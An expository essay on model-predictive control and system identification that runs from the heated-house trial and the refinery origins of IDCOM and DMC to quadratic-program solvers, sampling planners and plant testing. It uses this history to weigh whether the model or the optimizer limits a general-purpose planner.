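# Model-predictive control and system identification as a precedent for general-purpose planners

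## The controller that plans with a model, and the argument drawn from it

Model-predictive control (MPC) is a method for running a machine or an industrial process by computer. The computer uses a model of the machine or process to work out the best sequence of actions over the next few minutes or hours. It carries out only the first action, measures the result, and then works out a new sequence. Chemical engineers brought the method into regular use in the 1970s, and it has since spread to energy systems, robotics and aerospace. *Teaching model predictive control*, a paper on how universities should teach the subject, ranks it among the great success stories of control engineering.

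MPC is also useful for thinking about planning in general because it puts the search for a good plan and the knowledge of how a particular plant behaves in separate pieces of software. The two are hard to separate in a human planner, but engineers build and repair them separately in MPC, so fifty years of their work can help show which one limits a planner's performance.

### A heated house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes running MPC for a month in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. In control engineering, the plant is the thing being controlled, here the house with its heat pump and backup heater. The output is what the controller tries to steer, here the indoor temperature. The input is what the controller can set, here the electric power used for heating. In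 practice the thermostat accepted only temperature settings in half-degree steps, so the controller sent it the temperature planned for the next hour and relied on the heat pump's own electronics to reach it. Outdoor cold, sunshine, body heat and household appliances also affect the temperature, but the controller doesn't set them, so engineers call them disturbances. A constraint is a limit that every plan must respect, such as the heat pump's maximum power draw.

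A simple thermostat operates in closed loop, meaning that it uses feedback. It compares the measured temperature with a target, the setpoint, and turns the heating up or down accordingly. A heater on a fixed timer operates in open loop, because it runs regardless of the temperature. But a simple thermostat cannot plan ahead. The occupants of the Indiana house wanted 18 °C from midnight and 20 °C from six in the morning, and a device that reacts only to the present error will start warming the house at six, too late to reach 20 °C on time.

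The MPC computer went through the following cycle once an hour:

1. It measured the indoor temperature and fetched a weather forecast.
2. It used a plant model to predict how the temperature would move over the next 24 hours under a given schedule of heating power.
3. It searched for the schedule with the lowest cost that stayed within the power limits.
4. It applied the first hour of that schedule, and an hour later began again from a new measurement.

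The 24 hours are the horizon, or how far ahead the controller predicts and plans. The horizon moves forward each time the controller replans, so textbooks also call the method receding-horizon control. Each plan on its own is open-loop, meaning that it is computed without accounting for later temperature measurements. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, the feedback comes from starting every new plan with a new measurement.

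The plant model in the second step was a single equation:

C · dT/dt = (T_m − T)/R_m + (T_out − T)/R_out + Q_heating + Q_other

The left side is the rate at which the indoor temperature T changes, multiplied by C, the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. The right side adds up the heat flowing into the air from the building's thermal mass (roughly, its walls and floors, at temperature T_m), from outdoors (at T_out), from the heating, and from other sources such as sun, people and appliances. R_m and R_out are resistances to heat flow, and a better-insulated house has a larger R_out.

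An equation of this form suits many light wooden houses, but the values of C, R_m and R_out differ from house to house and have to be found for each one. System identification builds a plant model from measured inputs and outputs by testing the plant, fitting the model and validating it. Mulayim and colleagues fitted R_out to records from steady nights, then fitted R_m and C to periods when the temperature was changing. They needed the changing periods because a record in which the heating never varied would not show how fast the house responds to it. Engineers use the term excitation for variation in the inputs that is rich enough to reveal the response.

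The cost in the third step, which engineers call the objective, was the sum of three terms. These were the price of energy at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, a penalty on the highest planned power in any hour, which discourages a sudden burst of heating at six, and a penalty for every degree-hour away from the setpoint. The engineers set the discomfort penalty partly by judgement. Overnight they cut it to a fifth of its computed value, because a high night-time penalty would have stopped the controller from warming the house ahead of the morning. The controller saved 18.1 percent of the heat pump's energy compared with a constant setpoint, after adjustment for weather. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 4.4 to 30.9 percent, as one would expect from one house and one month.

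An MPC controller has a few separable parts. The optimizer searches for the best input sequence, and the plant model predicts what each sequence would do. The objective defines which sequence is best, and the constraints limit what the plan may do. A feedback correction brings the predictions back into line with measurements. None of these parts is tied to one piece of software. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), another textbook, calls MPC "a control architecture, not a particular numerical solver".

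The feedback correction is often simple. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) found that most commercial products handled stable plants by subtracting the predicted output from the measured one and adding the difference to every later prediction. If the model predicted 19.5 °C for seven o'clock and the thermometer reads 19.1 °C, the controller lowers its whole forecast by 0.4 degrees. This assumes that whatever caused the error will last, which is a good assumption if somebody has left a window open but a poor one if the front door was open for a minute. The rule also does not distinguish a disturbance from model mismatch, which is the difference between the model's predictions and the plant's behavior when nothing unusual is happening.

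### Refineries and their limits

Planning over a moving horizon was proposed before computers made it practical. Qin and Badgwell trace it to a controller that A. I. Propoi described in 1963 and to a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus, which described nearly the whole cycle of measuring, computing a plan very quickly, using its first portion, and measuring again. Both proposals remained theoretical. In the 1970s, two industrial groups separately put the idea into practice.

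Richalet, Rault and colleagues in France reported in *Model Predictive Heuristic Control* (1978) that their software had run about a dozen large industrial processes for more than a year. The software, IDCOM ("Identification and Command"), used one algorithm for both jobs. Its model treated each output as a weighted sum of past inputs. The algorithm identified the plant by solving for the weights from known inputs and outputs, and controlled it by solving for future inputs from the weights and the desired outputs.

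In the United States, Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, developed a version of the method that he called dynamic matrix control (DMC). Skogestad and Adams (2025), in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*, published his 1969 doctoral proposal, which already contains a numerical model of the plant's response, planned future moves, limits on the inputs and feedback for prediction errors. The first application came in 1973, when a strike had left the staff to run Shell's New Orleans refinery. Cutler, then process manager of a unit there, spent three or four months locked inside and, by his own account, wrote the program. Skogestad and Adams argue that the credit often given to Shell should go to him alone. The 1969 proposal supports them on the ideas, though a colleague supplied a program for fitting one of the models. Shell's engineers did not present the method until 1979, and Skogestad (2025),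 in *Original work on DMC by Charlie Cutler*, thinks it unlikely that Richalet and Cutler knew of each other's work before then. Both systems nonetheless used linear response models, quadratic objectives and a finite horizon.

Refineries wanted the method because, as Qin and Badgwell explain, the most profitable way to run a process unit is often at a point where several constraints meet, such as a furnace near its maximum temperature, a valve almost fully open and a product barely within specification. If the controller lets the output wander, the setpoint must stay well back from these limits. Richalet and colleagues report that on a refinery distillation column, IDCOM cut the standard deviation of one controlled temperature from 6.4 to 1.5 degrees. If the variation is roughly normal, staying on the right side of a limit 95 percent of the time takes a margin of about 1.64 standard deviations,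 so the setpoint could move from about 10.5 degrees away to about 2.5. They estimated the gain on that column at $150,000 a year, from a larger flow of the most valuable product, and attributed almost all of it to moving the setpoint rather than to the steadier temperature itself.

Earlier control theory had not worked well for refineries. Linear quadratic Gaussian control, which grew out of Rudolf Kalman's work in the early 1960s, also computes optimal inputs from a model, but its developers generally left constraints out. Qin and Badgwell add that the theory caught on faster in aerospace, where it was practical to derive accurate models from physics, than in refineries, where each unit is so individual that doing so is rarely worthwhile. They suspect that the habits and training of plant engineers mattered even more, so the history is only partial evidence that models decided where the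 theory spread.

### From refineries to planners

Richalet and colleagues drew a general lesson at the end of their paper. Given an input-output model of a process, "whatever this system could be", a computer can search for the inputs that control it, and nobody has to design a dedicated controller. "The stress is then on modeling", they wrote. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The same optimizer runs unlike plants.
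2. What changes from plant to plant is the model.
3. The model is what is hard to get.
4. So the model sets a planner's reach.

The argument extends naturally to artificial intelligence, where a learned model of how an environment responds to actions is called a world model. A generic planner is a search or optimization procedure that contains no knowledge of a particular domain and takes it from a supplied model. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), a LessWrong essay, describes much the same thing as a process that takes in a goal and returns a plan, and treats building and updating models as a separate ability. The essay focuses on retargeting, the use of one search procedure for many goals, whereas MPC is a precedent for using one procedure for many plants. The difference matters because, according to the essay, efficient search relies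 on heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look, which depend much more on the environment than on the goal. A planner that moves to a new environment might then need new heuristics as well as a new model. According to the essay, however, a planner can generate heuristics for itself by dropping some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier version.

For industrial MPC, the first step is well supported. Richalet and colleagues used one procedure on a refinery column, a power-station steam generator and a chemical plant, and by 1999 vendors reported about 4,500 installations. Qin and Badgwell wrote a single objective that approximately fitted every product they surveyed, and concluded that the form of the model largely defines a product's technical scope. The second step needs a correction, because objectives and constraints also change with the plant. In the Indiana house, for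 example, the overnight discomfort price had to be tuned by hand. The third step, a claim about effort, has some support, since many of the surveyed vendors regarded the plant test, the experiment that yields the data for the model, as the most important phase of an installation.

Even if all three hold, the conclusion does not follow from them alone. A part can be expensive to obtain without limiting performance. A house's foundations, for example, may cost more than its heating but have little effect on how warm it is. Optimization may also look easy only because engineers chose models that make the search easy.

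The fourth step has two readings. On the weak reading, a planner cannot plan well over what it does not model. The Indiana controller had no term for a window that someone opens every morning at eight. It could correct its forecast once the temperature fell, but it could not heat the house beforehand. Good results from feedback are therefore no evidence against the weak reading. Evidence against it would be a planner that prepares for an influence missing from its model, or one that does equally well whether or not its model includes the influence, on a task where preparation helps. The weak reading also does not require a detailed model. Richalet and colleagues found detailed knowledge of the process unnecessary for control, and one equation was enough for the house.

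The strong reading holds that improving the planner adds little. It can be tested by replacing the optimizer while keeping the model fixed, and large gains would count against it. An early case provides some evidence against it. The first version of DMC handled constraints by makeshift means. In 1983 Shell's engineers described a new version that kept the same kind of linear model but planned by solving a quadratic program, which minimizes a quadratic objective under linear constraints. They reported good control on problems with up to twelve inputs and twelve outputs, and found the method especially profitable when a plant had to move from one set of limits to another. However, the report comes from the company that built the system, and the older optimizer was weak at the limits where the profit lay, so later upgrades may not bring similar gains. A quadratic program of this kind is convex,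 meaning that a plan no small change can improve is the best possible plan, and standard software can find it. A more sophisticated optimizer may reach that plan sooner but cannot find a better one for the same model, objective and constraints. Planners whose search problems are not convex lack that guarantee, so for them the strong reading has to rest on experiments.

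## The optimizer: one calculation applied to many plants

Most industrial MPC controllers choose their inputs by solving a quadratic program. The steps from a plant model to that program are short, and a heated tank is enough to show them. Let y(k) be the tank's temperature at step k, in degrees above its surroundings, and let u(k) be the heat supplied during that step. Suppose the tank obeys

y(k+1) = 0.9·y(k) + 0.1·u(k)

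The tank then keeps 90 percent of its warmth from one step to the next and gains a tenth of a degree for every unit of heat. In practice an engineer would have to estimate 0.9 and 0.1 from a test on the tank, but this example assumes they are exact.

### From a model to a quadratic program

Applying the model twice gives the temperature two steps ahead:

y(k+2) = 0.81·y(k) + 0.09·u(k) + 0.1·u(k+1)

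The present temperature fixes the first term. The rest is a weighted sum of inputs that the controller has yet to choose. Each further step adds one more input to the sum, and the same pattern holds for any linear model. If U is the list of future inputs and Y the list of predicted outputs, then

Y = F + S·U

F is the forecast with no further heating, and S is a table showing how far each input moves each later output. For two steps of the tank, the rows of S are (0.1, 0) and (0.09, 0.1). Lee (2007), in *Model Predictive Control*, a seminar for chemical engineers, shows that the common linear models all lead to an equation of this form, so the rest of the calculation doesn't depend on which model the engineer picked. DMC is named after its version of S, the "dynamic matrix".

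The objective penalizes the squared distance of the outputs from a target r and the squared size of the inputs:

V = (Y − r)ᵀ Q (Y − r) + Uᵀ R U

Q and R hold the weights on each kind of cost. Substituting F + S·U for Y leaves U as the only unknown:

V = Uᵀ H U + gᵀ U + constant, where H = SᵀQS + R and g = 2SᵀQ(F − r)

Limits on the inputs are already linear in U, and limits on the outputs become linear in U after the same substitution, so the result is a quadratic program. Without limits, the formula U = −½H⁻¹g would give the best plan, but with them a computer has to search for it.

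Stellato, Banjac and colleagues (2017), in *OSQP*, wrote a widely used solver for such programs. It accepts any problem of the form

minimize ½xᵀPx + qᵀx subject to l ≤ Ax ≤ u

provided that the cost is convex. Nothing in this form refers to temperatures, valves or time. Investors use quadratic programs to choose portfolios, and machine-learning researchers use them to fit some kinds of classifier.

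Stellato and colleagues sort the solution methods into families. Active-set methods start with a guess about which limits will bind, solve the problem with those limits as equalities, and then revise the guess. In the worst case, the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of limits. Interior-point methods replace each limit with a penalty that rises steeply near it. They are reliable, but they gain little from starting at the previous answer, which is a drawback in MPC because each program closely resembles the last. First-order methods, which include OSQP, take many steps that each need little computation, and they reach a moderately accurate answer quickly. Stellato and colleagues argue that moderate accuracy is typically enough for small onboard computers, because the data are noisy and the cost function is somewhat arbitrary.

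In *Model predictive control (MPC)*, a worked example from the OSQP solver's documentation, little of the code is specific to the plant. The example plans ten steps ahead for a simulated quadcopter with four inputs and a state of 12 numbers, which gives a program with 172 unknowns. Two matrices describe the quadcopter's dynamics, as 0.9 and 0.1 do for the tank. The user also supplies limits (two of the angles must stay within 30 degrees), weights, a target and a horizon. The remaining lines are general. They assemble P, q, A, l and u, call the solver, apply the first input, and update l and u with the new state before solving again. The same lines would control the tank if a user replaced the two matrices with 0.9 and 0.1 and entered the tank's limits, weights, target and horizon.

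The quadcopter in this example moves according to the same two matrices that the planner uses, so this example, like the tank example, shows the calculation under a perfect model.

### The tank, step by step

Suppose the target is 10 degrees, the heater can supply between 0 and 20 units, and the controller looks only one step ahead. The objective is the squared error at the next step, (0.9·y + 0.1·u − 10)², which is zero when u = 100 − 9y. If that value is above 20, the best permitted choice is 20, because the squared error keeps falling as u rises toward it. Starting from 2 degrees, the controller proceeds as follows.

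| Step | Temperature now | Heat that would reach 10 | Heat applied | Temperature next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 82.0 | 20 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 65.8 | 20 | 5.42 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 51.2 | 20 | 6.88 |
| 4 | 6.88 | 38.1 | 20 | 8.19 |
| 5 | 8.19 | 26.3 | 20 | 9.37 |
| 6 | 9.37 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 10.00 |

From then on the controller supplies 10 units per step, which exactly replaces the heat the tank loses. No optimizer, even one with a longer horizon, could have warmed this tank in fewer steps, because the heater ran at full power until the last step.

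Now suppose an engineer moves the controller to a tank that responds faster:

y(k+1) = 0.5·y(k) + 0.5·u(k)

The engineer changes only the two coefficients in the code. The heat needed to reach the target is now (10 − 0.5·y)/0.5, which is 18 when y is 2 degrees. The heater can supply that much, so the temperature reaches 10 degrees in one step.

The model was exact both times, so the gain in speed came from the new tank. The example shows that one procedure can produce the best available behavior on two different plants when it has the right numbers for each. It does not show what happens when the numbers are wrong, as they would be if the engineer forgot to change them.

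### Approximate answers in commercial products

For the tank, the controller could work out the ideal input and cut it back to the limit, a shortcut called clipping. This gave the exact optimum because there was only one unknown. With more unknowns it can fail. Suppose a larger tank needs 30 units of heat from two heaters, and the second costs more to run:

V = (u₁ + u₂ − 30)² + 0.25·u₁² + u₂²

Without limits, the best plan is u₁ = 20 and u₂ = 5. If the first heater can supply only 14 units, clipping that plan to the limit gives 14 and 5, with a cost of 195. The best plan within the limit is 14 and 8, with a cost of 177, because the second heater makes up part of the shortfall.

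Qin and Badgwell found shortcuts of this sort in two leading products. Predictive Functional Control (PFC), sold by the French company Adersa, ignored the limits when the model was linear, solved the easy problem that remained, and clipped the result to the limits. DMC-plus, Aspen Technology's successor to DMC, set an input equal to its limit when it was about to break it, removed that input from the problem, and solved again for the others. On the two heaters, the DMC-plus procedure finds the correct answer, 14 and 8. In larger problems it can go wrong, because the first input fixed at its limit may no longer belong there after several others have been fixed.

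Both shortcuts keep the inputs within their hard limits, but neither generally returns the optimal plan. Qin and Badgwell judged the resulting performance typically acceptable but warned that the loss is difficult to predict. They criticized the use of shortcuts in refineries and petrochemical plants, where controllers run about once a minute and there is enough time to solve the program properly. They accepted that a good approximate answer may be the only option when a controller has a few milliseconds, as in missile tracking. They also cited a published example in which a controller designed without constraints, then patched to handle them, did much worse than MPC when the constraints were severe.

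Even the products that did solve the quadratic program did so inefficiently. Their computing time generally grew with the cube of the number of planned moves, so planning twice as many moves took about eight times as long. With methods already in the research literature, doubling the number of moves would only have doubled the time.

Customers bought large numbers of controllers that did not find the best plan, which gives some support to the strong reading of the argument about planners, that improving the optimizer adds little. But calling those controllers' plans "acceptable" is a judgement about ordinary operation. The shortcuts fall furthest short of the best plan when several constraints bind at once, which is where refineries make their money. Measuring that shortfall on working plants would be better evidence than sales.

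### Nonlinear plants and planners that need only a simulator

Many plants do not follow a linear model over their whole operating range. One remedy is sequential quadratic programming. The software replaces the nonlinear model with a linear approximation that is accurate near the current plan, solves the resulting quadratic program for a correction to the plan, and repeats.

*The acados software* (Frey, 2025) describes a version of this called the real-time iteration, which makes only one correction per sampling interval. Before a new measurement arrives, acados, an open-source package for nonlinear MPC, builds the next quadratic program around the existing plan. When the measurement arrives, it only has to solve that program and send out the input. The plan improves from one interval to the next while the plant is moving.

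Sampling planners use a simulator instead of a quadratic program. The simulator computes how the plant would respond to a sequence of inputs, starting from its present state. The planner tries many sequences in the simulator, scores each with the objective, and shifts its search toward those that score well. For the heated tank at 2 degrees, it might try inputs of 11, 14, 15, 18 and 20, get simulated temperatures of 2.9, 3.2, 3.3, 3.6 and 3.8, and choose 20. The planner never uses the coefficients 0.9 and 0.1 directly, so the simulator could instead contain thousands of lines of physics code or a neural network.

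The main methods differ in how they use the scores. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of sequences from a bell curve, keeps the best few, shifts and reshapes the curve to fit them, and draws again. Over several rounds, the curve narrows around a good plan. Path-integral control averages the whole batch, giving a sequence with cost J a weight proportional to exp(−J/λ). A large λ spreads the weight across many sequences, and as λ shrinks toward zero, the average approaches the lowest-cost sequence in the batch.

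Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Sampling*, describe something simpler still, which they call a corner case of both methods. Each cycle of predictive sampling has three steps:

1. Take the current plan and make copies of it with random noise added.
2. Run the plan and all the copies through the simulator from the present state.
3. Keep whichever has the lowest cost.

The planner stores a plan as a few points joined by a curve, so it has fewer numbers to search over. It clips the points to keep them within the input limits. Howell and colleagues built the method as a baseline that better algorithms should beat, and were surprised that it competed well with two planners that use derivatives, one of them much more complex.

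MuJoCo MPC, a program based on the MuJoCo physics simulator, includes all three planners. In simulation, it made a humanoid figure with 21 inputs stand up from the floor and get up again after a push. It also walked a four-legged robot over uneven ground and turned a cube to a chosen orientation in a robotic hand. Each update of the plan took between 1 and 20 milliseconds on one ordinary processor. The planning code had no separate routines for legs and fingers, but each task had its own objective. The humanoid's objective had six terms, with weights from 0.01 on joint speed to 100 on head height, and the hand's had three. A person had to choose these terms and weights, and the software includes sliders for adjusting them while the simulation runs.

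Such a crude search works partly because the problem changes while the computer is solving it. Howell and colleagues argue that after one step of improvement, it is usually better to measure the state again than to keep refining a plan based on an out-of-date measurement. The real-time iteration in acados relies on the same idea. Both planners only need to stay close enough to a good plan to keep improving it. Both also start each cycle from the previous plan, so each cycle builds on the work of earlier ones.

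The main restriction, according to Howell and colleagues, is that their software "can only control what MuJoCo can simulate". In practice the limit is tighter, because the planner must simulate many possible futures in the short time it has to choose an action. MuJoCo can simulate the humanoid about 4,000 times faster than real time on a single processor thread. Howell and colleagues find it hard to imagine simulating fluids, cloth or soft bodies that fast. A correct model of these could still be too slow for planning, so what a sampling planner can control depends on its model's speed as well as its accuracy.

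### Where the same calculation has run

The best-known count of industrial MPC comes from the vendors that Qin and Badgwell surveyed in 1999.

| Area | Linear MPC | Nonlinear MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Refining | 1,985 | 13 |
| Petrochemicals | 550 | – |
| Chemicals | 144 | 22 |
| Pulp and paper | 68 | 1 |
| Food processing | 51 | 9 |
| Furnaces | 45 | – |
| Mining and metallurgy | 37 | – |
| Polymers | 17 | 21 |
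| Utilities | 14 | 7 |
| Aerospace and defense | 13 | – |
| Air and gas | 10 | 18 |
| Automotive | 7 | – |
| Unclassified | 1,601 | 2 |
| Total | 4,542 | 93 |

Each vendor in the survey decided for itself what counted as one application, so a controller covering an entire chemical plant could count once, and so could an engine controller installed in thousands of cars. The largest application had 603 outputs and 283 inputs, while the smallest had a single variable. The survey left out controllers that companies such as ExxonMobil and DuPont installed themselves under license. One vendor later reported that its total had grown by 80 percent.

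The distribution of applications across industries is better evidence of reuse than the total. Refining makes up 67 percent of the classified linear applications, and refining, petrochemicals and chemicals together make up 91 percent. Two refinery columns need different coefficients, but they are similar kinds of plant, so thousands of them are weak evidence of how widely one optimizer can be reused. Industries with fewer applications are more informative, especially where the applications come from one company. Adersa, which sold two linear control products, including PFC, accounted for all the aerospace, defense and automotive cases, along with 280 in refining, 42 in furnaces and 41 in food processing.

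The 4,542 linear applications and 93 nonlinear ones show that wide reuse in 1999 depended on linear models, which make the search easy. Nonlinear plants may still have been common, since engineers often used linear models for them near a normal operating point.

Later totals are vaguer. In 2007 Lee referred to "tens of thousands of worldwide installations", still mostly in oil and petrochemicals, but did not break the number down by industry. Since then, open-source packages have provided a different kind of evidence, because anyone can see that different projects use the same package.

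The acados developers maintain a list, *Related Projects*, that includes openpilot, a driver-assistance system that supports more than 150 makes and models of car and uses acados for both steering and speed. The list also includes quadrotors, legged robots, large wind turbines, an electric motor, small power grids and a test vessel meant to lead to autonomous water taxis. COIN-OR, an open-source optimization project, lists a diesel engine on a test bench, machine tools and a boom crane as applications of qpOASES, an active-set solver for quadratic programs. Miller and Johnsen use OSQP, the solver in the quadcopter example, in an MPC package whose worked example controls a linear model of the firing of a population of neurons.

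Lists like these are biased toward successes, since developers have little reason to record abandoned projects. They also mix machines in daily use with laboratory experiments, and they omit how long each model took to build. They are still good evidence that one piece of code can plan for both a car and a crane, because one working case of each is enough to show that.

Faster solvers contributed a lot to this spread. *acados* (2019), the paper that introduced the package, credits efficient solvers on embedded computers with a big role in bringing MPC to real-time applications. A quadrotor can't wait a minute for its next input, as a refinery can. In the 1970s, optimization was too slow to fly a quadrotor with MPC even with a perfect model, so the optimizer has also limited which plants the method could control.

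### What "the same optimizer" means

*Teaching Predictive Control Using Specification-based Summative Assessments* (2022) describes moving MPC to a new application as "conceptually as simple as changing the dynamics model, constraints and the objective". This is a fair description within one package, but "the same optimizer" is used more loosely across the industry.

The products in the 1999 survey shared an outline. The general objective that Qin and Badgwell wrote for them penalizes four things:

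- outputs that stray from their desired path
- outputs that break their limits
- inputs that stray from their preferred values
- inputs that change abruptly

The products differed a good deal within that outline. Most computed a series of future moves for each input, but Adersa's HIECON computed only one, and PFC represented the whole future input as a smooth curve with a few adjustable numbers. Most combined all the goals into one weighted sum, but HIECON first minimized the output errors and then used any remaining freedom to bring the inputs to their preferred values.

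Choosing one exact solver over another affects only the computing time, but the other differences between algorithms change the plan itself. A controller that may plan only one move can miss a good plan that needs two, and Qin and Badgwell call the resulting loss difficult to quantify. The survey therefore shows that several related algorithms, rather than one, ran the 4,542 plants, and that each vendor could carry its own algorithm from plant to plant. The argument about planners depends only on the vendors' ability to do this, since it concerns what changes when a given controller moves to a new plant.

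Even then, engineers usually adjust a few of the optimizer's settings for each plant, most clearly the horizon. Vendors generally made it long enough for the effects of every planned move to settle. After a change in heating, the slow tank, with coefficients 0.9 and 0.1, takes 22 steps to cover 90 percent of the distance to its final temperature, while the fast tank takes four. The slow tank therefore needs a longer horizon, which would waste computation on the fast tank. An engineer can calculate the right length for each from the model's coefficients.

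## System identification: how a plant model is obtained

So far the heated tank's two coefficients, 0.9 and 0.1, have simply been given. On a working plant, engineers usually get such numbers by running a short pre-test and then a longer plant test, choosing a form for the model, fitting its coefficients and validating the result.

### One crude unit, tested twice

A crude unit makes the first split of crude oil into naphtha, heavier products and residue. Zhu (2002), in *New Developments in Industrial MPC Identification*, describes one whose main column had a DMC controller with 19 inputs, 3 measured disturbances and 36 outputs. Any of the 22 inputs and disturbances might affect any output, so the model could include up to 792 separate responses.

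Qin and Badgwell give three reasons for running a pre-test. Moving each input shows whether the instruments and the simple controllers on individual valves need adjusting, and how long each output takes to settle. It also supplies data for a rough first model.

In the usual protocol reported in a 1999 survey, engineers made 8 to 15 step changes in each input while holding the others steady. The steps had to be large enough to make the output signal at least six times the noise. The test ran around the clock for 5 to 15 days with engineers watching. Nobody could retune the valve controllers during the test, because that would have changed the plant the engineers were modeling. Operators could intervene to avert a critical situation, but their moves had to be uncorrelated with one another.

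Repeating the steps averages out other disturbances to the plant during the test. According to Zhu, halving the model's error requires either doubling the size of the steps or making the test four times as long. Large steps push products off specification, so engineers often have to test for more days instead.

On the crude unit, the first test moved one input at a time and took about 14 days. The resulting controller performed poorly, and the engineers suspected the model. In four days they retested 13 of the 19 inputs, moving several at once with signals that switched between two levels at random times. The software fitted a model, estimated an error bound for each response, and graded the responses from A to D. The engineers put most of the A and B responses into the controller and commissioned it in two weeks. Product quality then varied much less, and the column left less of its feed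 as residue.

The two tests are not quite comparable, because the second left out six inputs. Zhu also works for the company that sells the software used in the second test. Still, a DMC controller that had disappointed with one model worked well with another.

### What each form of model can represent

The step response, the plainest form of model, lists how far the output has moved one step after a unit rise in the input, two steps after, and so on. For the tank, the list runs 0.10, 0.19, 0.27, 0.34 and onward toward 1. Engineers need to assume very little about the plant to use this form, and a delay appears as zeros at the start of the list. The drawback is that the list is long. Qin and Badgwell report that products typically used 30 to 120 numbers for each response. The tank needs 44 to cover 99 percent of its rise, although two coefficients describe it completely. Estimating more numbers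 from the same noisy data makes each one less certain. The basic form also fails for a plant that never settles, such as a storage tank with a constant outflow, whose level keeps rising while inflow exceeds outflow.

A transfer function relates the output to a few of its own past values and a few past inputs, as the tank's equation does. It is compact and can describe plants that never settle, but the engineer has to decide how many past values to include and how long the delay is. If the equation includes too few past values, more data will not correct it.

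State-space models add internal variables that link several outputs. Qin and Badgwell describe a reactor with four beds in series. A disturbance in the first bed eventually heats the other three, but the typical step-response controller treats the four temperatures as independent and corrects each one separately. A state-space model can represent heat moving from bed to bed, so a measurement at the first bed improves the forecast for the rest.

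These models are usually linear, so doubling an input doubles its effect, and the effects of several inputs add up. The one-at-a-time plant test depends on this. When a variable is clearly nonlinear, engineers can sometimes transform it, for example by modeling the logarithm of a product's impurity.

First-principles models, like the equation for the Indiana house, start from balances of mass and energy and take their coefficients from test data. One commercial product typically used between 10 and 100 such equations. These models cost more to develop, but they predict over a much wider range than the test data covered.

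Neural networks can fit nonlinear behavior without a physical model, but they become unreliable outside the range of their training data. One product, Aspen Target, therefore computed a confidence index while it ran. When the index fell, the software gradually switched from the network to a linear model.

### Fitting the tank's two coefficients

Most commercial packages fit a model by making its prediction errors small. Suppose an engineer knows that the tank follows

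y(k+1) = a·y(k) + b·u(k)

but not what a and b are. For any guess at the two, the model predicts the next temperature from the present one, and the prediction error ε is the measured temperature minus the predicted one. The prediction-error method chooses the a and b that minimize the average squared error:

V(a, b) = (1/N) · Σ [y(k+1) − a·y(k) − b·u(k)]²

Here the engineer switches the heater on and off for four steps and reads the temperature to the nearest tenth of a degree.

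| Step | Temperature now | Heat | Temperature next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 20 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 20 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 0 | 4.6 |

At the minimum, the slope of V is zero in both a and b. This gives two equations, whose numbers are sums of products from the table:

56.01·a + 108·b = 61.32

108·a + 800·b = 178

The solution is a = 0.900 and b = 0.101. The true values are 0.9 and 0.1, and the small error in b comes from rounding the thermometer readings.

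The fitted model's error matters more over a long horizon. With a steady 10 units of heat, the model is wrong by about 0.01 degrees at each step, but the errors accumulate, and it predicts a final temperature of 10.1 instead of 10. Qin and Badgwell distinguish two ways of fitting. Equation-error fitting, used here, starts each prediction from the latest measurement. It needs only linear algebra, but measurement noise biases the result. Output-error fitting runs the model on its own past predictions, as a planner does. It avoids that bias if the noise is purely random, but it requires a search for the coefficients, which can stop at a poor answer.

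The general version of the method also models the disturbances. It writes the output as

y = G·u + H·e

where G is the plant, e is a series of unpredictable shocks, and H describes how each shock lingers. The prediction error becomes ε = H⁻¹·(y − G·u), which removes the part of the disturbance that its recent course makes predictable. Jørgensen and Lee, in *Recent Advances and Challenges in Process Identification*, call the method the norm in industry, but add that control designers seldom use the disturbance part of the model.

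Engineers validate a fitted model by checking whether it is good enough for its purpose. They traditionally compare simulated outputs with measured ones and check whether the size and direction of each response make physical sense. Ljung's *Identification, Model Validation and Control* adds two checks on the remaining errors, which are whether they are unpredictable and whether they still depend on the input. If the tank model's errors grew each time the heater came on, the model would be missing part of the heater's effect.

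### Why the plant has to be disturbed

Suppose that the engineer is not allowed to disturb the tank, which sits at 10 degrees with 10 units of heat. Every row of the table now reads 10, 10, 10, and the only thing it reveals is that

10·a + 10·b = 10

Any pair that adds up to 1 fits perfectly, no matter how much of this data is collected. The true pair, 0.9 and 0.1, fits, but so does 0.5 and 0.5, which describes the much faster tank in the earlier example.

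The shape of the test signal also affects how much can be learned from it. A very slow signal shows where the output settles but little about how it gets there, while a very fast one ends before the plant has had time to respond. Many identification packages therefore use signals that jump between two levels at irregular intervals, which excite slow and fast behavior together. According to Zhu, doubling the average time between jumps halves the error for slow behavior and doubles it for fast behavior.

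It would be convenient to identify models from the large amounts of data that plants record in ordinary operation. *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data* (Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm that searched 37 months of records from 195 control loops at a chemical plant for periods when the input had moved and the movement helped predict the output. It flagged about 1.45 percent of the samples, including every period in which the plant's engineers had run known experiments. It rejected one temperature record in which the output swung widely, because the input had barely moved and an outside disturbance had caused the swings.

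The exact percentage depends on thresholds that Bittencourt and colleagues chose. They were also looking for data to fit simple models with one input and one output. An MPC model must include the effects of each input on several outputs, so the share of data usable for MPC would probably be smaller.

### Data gathered under feedback

Most plants already have controllers running, and these distort the record in two ways. Measure the tank's temperature and heat as deviations from their normal values, and suppose that a simple controller supplies two extra units of heat for every degree the tank is too cold, so u = −2·y. Substituting this into the tank's equation gives

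y(k+1) = (a − 2b)·y(k) = 0.7·y(k)

The record determines only the value of a − 2b. The values a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 fit, but so do a = 0.7 and b = 0, which would mean the heater has no effect, and a = 0.5 and b = −0.1, which would mean heating cools the tank.

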